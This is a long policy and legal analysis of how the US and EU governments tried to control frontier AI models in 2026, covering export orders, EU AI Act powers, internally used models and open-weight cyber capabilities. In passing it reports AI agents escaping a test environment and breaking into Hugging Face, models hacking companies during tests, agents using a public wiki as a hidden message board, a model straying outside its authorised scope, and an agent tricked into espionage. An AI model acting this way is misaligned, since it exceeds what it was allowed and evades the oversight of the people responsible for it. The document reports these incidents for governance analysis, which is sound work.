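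The government got its way on the filter. Alex Stamos, a security specialist quoted in the online commentary *Fable 6*, expected such filters to drive security companies toward Chinese models, though *Fable 6* considers this an exaggeration. But officials were in a hurry to end the dispute. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable back in general release "as soon as possible", and Rozenshtein thinks a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Structural power could therefore explain why the order ended so quickly, even though it did not prevent the order.

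### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Besides physical goods, the regulations cover software and "technology", which the act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague there has exported it to India, unless the colleague is a lawful permanent resident. Because of this rule, the June letter could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

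The Commerce Department can make a general rule by publishing a draft and taking comments. It can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular items. The requirement takes effect immediately. HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025, about exports of its products to China.

The June letter cited two provisions, according to another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both provisions are public, but it is doubtful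 whether they cover a company that answers questions sent to it over the internet.

Rozenshtein's analysis depends on what the government was controlling. Model weights fit export law best, because they are a specific item that someone could copy and take away. But when a customer uses Fable, the weights stay on the servers. A control on weights alone would therefore not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

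Commerce might instead have been controlling what the model writes. Instructions for a cyberattack could count as information necessary to use attack software, which the regulations already cover. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify keeping every foreigner from every answer, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

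If Commerce was controlling access itself, its legal position was weak. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying code or technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use of controlled technology under the export rules, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018.

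The number of people the letter covered is another problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it says that using this concern to require a licence for every foreign person, in every country, is unprecedented. The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

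Foreigners may not have been the main concern, because a gap in Fable's filters would be as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one abroad. According to a reporter's post on Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." A single post is thin evidence, but if it is accurate, Commerce used a power over exports to take a product away from Americans, which is not what export law is for.

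Rozenshtein nevertheless calls the legal framework plausible on its face, so it would be too strong to say the order was simply illegal. He mainly criticizes Commerce for sending a letter that contained no standards and relied on contested facts. He argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to pass a law that sets out when and how.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

When the letter arrived, Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government in court. The Pentagon had wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The administration threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then turned to other penalties, including Trump's February order to the federal agencies. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk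 to national security, a label no American company had received before.

The government could have simply stopped buying from Anthropic, as any customer can when it dislikes a supplier's terms. The designation goes further because it can also frighten away other customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

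The courts have disagreed about the case. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, which Rozenshtein had called legally dubious in June. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late October.

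Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with the label. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers are reportedly helping the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. The agency would be unlikely to want their help if it thought the company might sabotage its systems.

There is also some evidence that the June order was part of the same quarrel. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. But Commerce, not the Pentagon, sent the letter, so Hegseth's reaction is better evidence of his own motives than of Lutnick's. The warning also came from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success.

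### Presidential regulation

Two law professors, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), had already described this style of government in *Presidential Regulation*. They use the title phrase for economic rules that a president makes under his own statutory or constitutional powers, without going through Congress or the usual agency process. They attribute the practice to presidents of both parties, and count President Biden's rules for AI developers as an example. Courts give presidents extraordinary deference in foreign affairs, and the line between foreign and domestic matters is blurry. A president who presents an economic rule as a matter of national security can therefore expect gentler review. Meyer and Sitaraman consider the resulting rules less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary regulations. They also think that stricter scrutiny of the agencies has encouraged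 presidents to work this way.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the idea to the June order. The idea fits imperfectly, because a cabinet department issued the order under provisions that give the department powers. But the order had all the weaknesses that Meyer and Sitaraman describe. Commerce did not publish the letter when it sent it, gave no standard that Anthropic could meet, and withdrew the controls after 18 days.

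The pressure on OpenAI in the same month is a clearer example. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that there was no formal order and that Lutnick personally made a warning call. This account is secondhand, but OpenAI had reason to comply even without a detailed threat, because Fable had been shut down two weeks earlier. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and it ended within weeks after informal negotiations.

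On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary executive order had become an involuntary licensing system. In a post quoted in *Fable 6*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which supports this conclusion because it implies that the model needed approval. The Center for American Progress calls such actions a stark contradiction of the order's clause against licensing. They may not legally contradict it, because the clause limits only what that section of the order authorises and Commerce relied on other powers. Still, a developer who read the order on 2 June would not have expected what happened on 12 June.

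Companies that depend on official goodwill also become reluctant to ask what the rules are. PYMNTS reported that industry representatives told Politico they hesitated to press the White House for answers for fear of bringing export controls on themselves. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives from an industry that had donated heavily to Trump's campaign were asking for a formal framework by the end of June.

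*Fable 6* quotes Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has also proposed handing over 5% of itself, with other AI companies giving up similar stakes. The money would go into a fund that pays dividends to citizens, an idea that Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have both suggested in some form. The newspaper added that a stake could help secure good relations with the administration. The proposal may be a sincere attempt to share the gains from AI, but a company under published rules should not have to give up equity to stay on good terms with the government.

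On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

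The accord is more open than the request to OpenAI, since the public at least knows what the companies promised. It is also voluntary, so it doesn't take away any company's right of appeal. That would change if officials punished a company for breaking it, for instance by deciding that its next model posed a diversion risk. The company would then face a legal penalty for breaking a promise that wasn't legally binding. This is speculation, but every company that signed the accord knows what Commerce did in June.

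### The case for acting first

Officials had good reason to be afraid of what these models could do. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into spying on about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues in software, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has said it is not misplaced to call frontier AI "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

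A slow response could also have been useless. If Amazon had found a general way around Fable's filters, a month of public comment would have given attackers that long to use the tool, and a later recall would not have undone their intrusions. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things. Hoefer points out that this assumes a standard under which a government should act only if a model adds to what attackers can already do. A government could instead act whenever a model has a dangerous capability, even if attackers can already get it elsewhere. He thinks critics dismiss this second standard too easily, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. Officials would also find the second standard easier to apply, since they would not need to know what every other model can do.

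Almost every frontier model has some capability that officials could call dangerous, so an agency that uses the second standard can single out nearly any company it likes. That makes it important to apply the standard to every company, but in June only Anthropic received an order.

Secrecy is easier to defend. Officials could hardly publish instructions for getting past the filters of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. But they could have given Anthropic the evidence in writing without making it public. The four House members offered to hold a classified meeting, and judges can examine secret evidence in private.

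Defenders of the order can also say that the government had no better law. Congress had not given any agency the power to block a dangerous model, a power Amodei had called for two days before the letter arrived. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort. But the administration was partly to blame for the lack of alternatives. In January 2025, Trump had rescinded a Biden order that included a scheme for Commerce to collect the results of developers' own safety tests. In May 2026, Lawfare was already warning that the government had no reliable way to work through disagreements over frontier AI.

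Even the existing export rules offered a better option. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce knew which technical features worried it, it could publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, so that all developers would know the threshold. CAISI already tests frontier models before release, but Hoefer argues that a published standard is still needed to link the results to particular restrictions.

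These arguments justify the first few days of the order much better than the rest. An official who fears a disaster on a Friday evening may reasonably stop a model first and explain later. By the following Friday, Commerce could have given Anthropic written reasons and a test to pass. On Thursday of that week, members of Congress were still asking what the evidence and criteria were.

### How the two episodes score

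| Test | June export order | Supply-chain-risk designation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision under published authority | In part: the provisions are public, but their use for remote access is doubtful | Disputed: an appeals panel upheld it, a district court found retaliation |
| Review by a body that can reverse it | Barely | Yes |
| Both sides obey the result | Anthropic did; no court ruling tested the government | Open until the litigation ends |

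Court review of the June order was available in principle. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the order aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Mayer Brown described the suit as pending on 30 June, the day Commerce withdrew the controls. The withdrawal probably left the court with nothing to block. In the Pentagon dispute, the district court ruled about six months after Trump's order to the agencies. At that pace, a ruling on the June order would have come more than five months after the order ended. A judge can freeze an order within days, but the government would have cited national security and relied on the exemption of most export decisions from ordinary review.

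The Pentagon dispute therefore scores better, although the evidence of a bad motive is stronger there. A court heard that evidence and ruled on it, and another court can still change the outcome. The request to OpenAI scores lowest of the three because there was no decision under a published rule and nothing for a court to review.

Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by negotiating, but eight months after its dispute with the Pentagon began, it was still waiting for a final ruling on the designation. If other developers make the same comparison and also choose to negotiate, a court may never decide whether remote use of a model is an export. Commerce could then send another letter on the same doubtful authority.

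## Whether withholding a model weakens the rules

A developer that stops selling a model in one country may fully comply with that country's law. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff may not be covered by the law, and one that refuses an inspection usually breaks it.

### Four disputes over leaving a market

Most of the evidence on leaving a market comes from Meta, which has withheld products from whole countries or regions several times since 2021. Its disputes with Australia and Canada were about news.

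In early 2021, Australia's parliament was about to pass a law making large platforms pay news publishers. If the two sides could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. Facebook (now Meta) said the bill was based on a misunderstanding of its relationship with publishers, and on 18 February it blocked news in Australia. The block also took down pages of health departments, charities and emergency services. Facebook called that a mistake, but in 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported whistleblowers' claims that the company had deliberately made the block broad to pressure legislators.

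Five days after the block began, the government offered amendments. Before applying the law to a platform, the treasurer would have to consider its existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice. Facebook restored news and parliament passed the law that week. The arbitration system survived, but in the following years no treasurer applied it to any platform. Google and Facebook avoided it by signing deals with publishers, worth more than A$200 million a year by common estimates. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. That December the government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers. The charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news, so Meta could not avoid it by blocking news again.

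Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in August. This time the government did not amend the law. Google also threatened to remove news, then settled for C$100 million a year, well below the roughly C$172 million the government had estimated it would owe. Meta pays nothing, because the law covers only platforms that make news available. The block hurt publishers and readers. A year into it, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms, and that almost a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Canadians used Facebook about as much as before.

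Meta had always said that news was worth little to it. Its block on news in Canada has lasted for years, which suggests it meant this, although it may also have wanted to warn other legislatures, such as California's, which was considering a similar bill. In August 2025, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, hinted that his government might reconsider the law. So Meta could still get what it wanted, but only after Canadians had gone years without news on its platforms.

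OpenAI's threat to the EU was much weaker. Sam Altman said in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the AI Act, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He worried that a draft might class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces how the EU's rules for general-purpose models developed. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had campaigned for such rules. Member states had agreed on some duties by late 2022. In June 2023, weeks after Altman spoke, the European Parliament proposed a tiered regime, and the agreement reached that December kept it, with stricter duties for the most capable models. The final law does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI had lobbied for this,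 but it began doing so in 2022, before Altman's threat. OpenAI has since signed the code of practice that developers can use to show they comply.

Meta went further than OpenAI in July 2024, when it said it would not offer the EU its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The immediate dispute was over data protection law, not the AI Act. A month earlier, Ireland's data protection authority had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta still planned to offer the models in Britain, which has nearly the same data protection law, so it was probably objecting to how EU regulators were applying the law.

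The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the multimodal models directly. This hurt European developers, though people could still use products that others had built on the models. The EU did not change its law in response. Meta began training on Europeans' posts in May 2025, after it had made changes that satisfied the Irish authority and a German court had refused to stop it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the data protection rules to make AI training easier, but by then much of European industry was asking for looser rules, so Meta's decision to withhold the models was at most a small part of the reason.

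Governments made concessions to Facebook (now Meta) in Australia and to Google in Canada, both times before the rule had taken effect. Meta lost little revenue by blocking news, and it kept the rest of its business in the country. A developer that withdrew all its models from Europe would lose its main source of revenue there, so a threat to do so is less credible. It could more easily follow Meta's example by withholding only its newest model.

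### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological incidents among those risks. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

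The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four articles that now give the Commission power over developers.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
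| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. On paper, the procedure passes the tests of authority and review more clearly than anything the US government did in June.

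The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The second date may be the day the Commission confirmed them. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. The other, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request.

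The Commission already had reason to question both companies. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests. Officials told Reuters that both developers had informed the Commission before the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. On 11 September, after reports of further incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

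By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had announced no breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Three days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the laboratories' incidents as the first real test of enforcement. The evidence up to mid-October shows that the Commission will ask questions and talk about a recall, but not yet that a developer would change a model on the Commission's orders.

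### Recalling a model from a company that is leaving

A recall is the harshest order available under the Act, and it would hurt a developer that wants to keep its European customers. But if a developer stops selling a model in Europe rather than change it, there is nothing left to recall, and criminals elsewhere could still use the unaltered model to attack a European hospital.

A recall also takes the AI model off the European market, which is what the company was threatening to do. The power to order one is therefore not much help to officials who hesitate to enforce a rule because European businesses would lose a tool they depend on. In the bargaining model above, closing the market changes the developer's choice only when the developer would rather comply than leave.

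A company that leaves the European market would still owe fines for breaches it committed while it sold models there. The Commission could collect from a European subsidiary or its bank accounts. Collecting beyond those assets would be difficult because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign governments' penalties. A fine for past conduct also does not change how the company uses the model afterwards.

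The Commission is in a stronger position if a developer removes one model but goes on selling others. It can still demand information about the models on sale, and it calculates any fine on the company's worldwide turnover. Google, Microsoft and Meta have large European businesses in advertising, software or cloud services that they are unlikely to abandon over one AI model. A developer with no presence in Europe is the hardest to reach. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that enforcement depends on the developer being subject to European jurisdiction, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights.

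### Keeping a model from inspectors

While a developer keeps a model on sale in the European market, it cannot lawfully hide that model from the Commission. Refusing an information request, giving misleading answers and denying evaluators access are each offences in themselves, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the safety rules, so a company with a serious breach to hide might be tempted to refuse. But a refusal is much easier to prove than a badly managed risk, and it would give the Commission a reason to move on to restricting or recalling the model.

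A developer is more likely to delay reporting than to refuse. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen considers the date important because, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the matter for weeks. If they did wait, the Commission could not ask about the matter during those weeks because it did not know about it. Since November 2025, employees have been able to report violations to the Commission confidentially, and the Commission added 38 staff to the AI Office as its enforcement powers began.

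### Models that the public never gets

Developers usually use a new model internally before they release it, as OpenAI did for six months with GPT-4. In 2026, developers began announcing powerful models while saying that most people could not use them.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners it had selected and vetted, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that people without security training could reportedly use it to build working attacks. Anthropic said it wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare, according to another commentary on Mondaq. OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters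 on 28 September.

Mythos Preview had outside customers, so limiting their number did not exempt it from the law. A model that only its developer's staff use is harder to classify, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market.

The Hugging Face break-in made this an urgent question. OpenAI's own report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for Lawfare, quotes that finding and argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, works through the legal case in detail. Its main argument for covering general-purpose models has four premises:

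1. The Act applies to a developer that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and the definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. An AI system is a model combined with the software and tools that let it do things. A model that does useful work inside a company is almost always part of one.
3. According to Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
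4. The duties for general-purpose models apply to every model placed on the market.

If all four are right, a developer takes on the duties when its staff start using the model, even if it never sells a copy.

The first premise depends on where the use takes place. A company that runs a system only for staff in California is not obviously using it in the Union. Pistillo gives two reasons the Act might still apply. It also covers organisations located in the EU that use AI systems, which might include a foreign developer's European staff, and it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, but a developer could block its staff there from using one model, and would lose far less by doing so than by leaving the European market.

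The third premise is weaker still, because it rests on a recital. The Act's binding text mentions both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for AI systems, but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let a recital override them. Pistillo relies on that rule to reject a broad reading of a different recital, and a developer's lawyers could use the same rule against this one.

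Recital 97 also exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market when its internal use fails either condition. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model could well count as essential to a product, while one that employees only study probably would not.

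Two further exemptions could defeat the argument even if every premise holds. One covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from product development. By that analogy, a model trained to show how deception arises would be exempt, but one that speeds up the training of commercial models would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, does science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development.

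The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It might well have covered the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI was testing its models at the time. 虎嗅网 argues that the internal research model was outside the Act's definitions for this reason. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI did have to report the incident, but warn that the Act may not cover future ones.

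There is therefore a fairly strong case that the Act covers a model that staff in Dublin use every day to build products, but a weak case that it covers a research model being tested in California. No court has ruled on either question. A developer avoids less regulation by delaying a sale than by never selling, because once the Act covers a model, the duty to assess and reduce its risks also applies to the period before release.

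Legislators can close the gap by choosing a different trigger for the rules, as Australia's government proposed to do for news. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also covers development and requires yearly outside audits. However, 虎嗅网 points out that both states still tie their main disclosure duties to deployment.

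### Safety practice or private control

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview can be read as good safety practice. Mondaq notes that guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends the same steps, including staged access, vetted users and monitoring for misuse. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the EU's code of practice even better. Developers that sign the code promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Holding back a model that a company cannot control therefore serves the purpose of the rules. But the promise also covers use, so OpenAI would need to make the same judgement before letting its own researchers work with the model.

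The same restriction let a private company decide who could protect themselves. Banks on Anthropic's list could look for flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools, while other banks had to wait. No statute set the criteria, and organisations that Anthropic turned down could not appeal to a public body. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to the later Mythos 5 and to GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced its first partners.

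Anthropic may have had excellent reasons to limit access to Mythos and still have held a power that governments usually keep for themselves when they license weapons or dangerous materials. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to read as an attempt at control, since the company gave up sales and favoured no outside customer. But OpenAI alone decided that the model was too risky to release, and it could reverse that decision.

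Limited releases would be easier to defend if firms published their criteria for access and gave written reasons for refusals, especially if a public authority could add recipients. The Commission cannot impose this under Article 93, which lets it take a model off the market but not require a company to supply one. EU competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to deal with a customer it has refused, but these cases tend to take years, and a lead in finding software flaws may last only months.

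## Whether open release puts a model beyond regulation

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because other people will have saved copies and can pass them on. It can, however, resume selling a model in Europe a week after stopping, or move its headquarters back after relocating to Texas.

When a developer releases a model's weights, both the developer and the regulator lose control of the model. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse, ban customers, add a filter when someone gets past the old one, and withdraw the model if nothing else works. These measures all require control over access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often train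 the refusals out.

Publishing the weights also costs the developer revenue. The developer can still charge for access to the model, but any other company with enough chips can too, unless the licence forbids it, and those companies don't have to recover the cost of training.

### Who could credibly threaten to publish

In the bargaining model above, the developer earned 3.2 in the regulator's market and would have paid 1.5 to comply with the rule. Suppose that 3.2 is a fifth of its worldwide profit of 16. Leaving the market would forfeit only that fifth, but publishing the weights could reduce profit everywhere, because they cannot be published in only one country. If publication cut worldwide profit by 10%, the developer would lose 1.6, more than compliance would cost. If it stayed in the regulator's market, it would also still have to pay for compliance, because the order would apply to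 the copy it sells there.

A regulator should therefore doubt a threat of open release from a company that lives by selling access. Anthropic owes its suppliers about $900 billion over the coming years and could hardly pay them if its customers could get Claude elsewhere at the cost of running it. Threatening to release a dangerous model would also give officials a strong reason to go to court immediately.

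A threat to publish a model is more believable from a company that is close to bankruptcy or expects the government to seize the model anyway. Companies that publish models as a business strategy also lose little by doing so. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run open models. But such a company would probably publish its model regardless of what the regulator did, so the regulator would gain nothing by giving way.

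No company is reported to have threatened a regulator with publishing model weights in the main disputes so far, over Fable, the Pentagon's contract, OpenAI's restructuring and the European rules. Companies instead negotiated, sued, held models back or talked of leaving. A private threat might never become public. Still, the leading closed developers would lose so much by publishing their weights that open release matters much less as a bargaining tactic than as something other companies do for their own reasons.

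### What testers found in Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for building web pages and apps, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. British and American government testers published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight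 model. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

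The first result is the clearest evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, because a gap of 20 tasks in 41 is too large to be luck. The count of completed attacks is much weaker evidence, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%.

UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route to the end. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This is worrying for organisations such as a dental practice with old software, but it is little evidence of whether the model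 could attack a bank with a security team.

The testers also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have these safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a closed model with working filters would therefore find less difference between them than the table suggests.

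### How many months the gap lasts

AISI measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by counting the months between its release and that of a closed model that performs about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short hacking tasks. On the longer network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

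Other estimates are in the same range. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May and found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Opus 4.6 in July. The article calls Opus 4.6 about six months older than GLM-5.2, but AISI's release dates put the difference at four months. The Mozilla report of September put the general gap at just over four months, and Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking was six to seven months. Open models seem to have narrowed the gap since 2025, but the 2026 figures measure different abilities in different ways and do not show a steady trend.

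An order that keeps a dangerous ability out of closed models gives defenders only a few months to prepare, unless it also stops others from publishing an open model with the same ability. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would appear between August and November. But AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump, and in July Kimi K3 still fell far short of the best closed models.

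### How export law treats a published file

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The main obstacle is an old exclusion in the Export Administration Regulations, which generally don't cover published technology. Technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on.

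The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it wrote the first export category for model weights in January 2025. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the category covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but left out published ones. A developer could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Dubai, but not to publish them for anyone to download. According to Tech Policy Press, the practical reason is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. Commerce did not enforce the category, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule that created it.

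A developer under an order like the one Anthropic received in June might publish the weights first and then argue that the exclusion meant they were no longer subject to the regulations. Prosecutors would probably reply that posting the file was itself an export without a licence. WilmerHale notes that the exemption for published weights also depended on the developer's licence terms, so an American company that restricted redistribution might not qualify. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, but does not discuss how such terms would affect the exemption. Licence terms affect who is liable, but they do not bring back copies that others have already downloaded.

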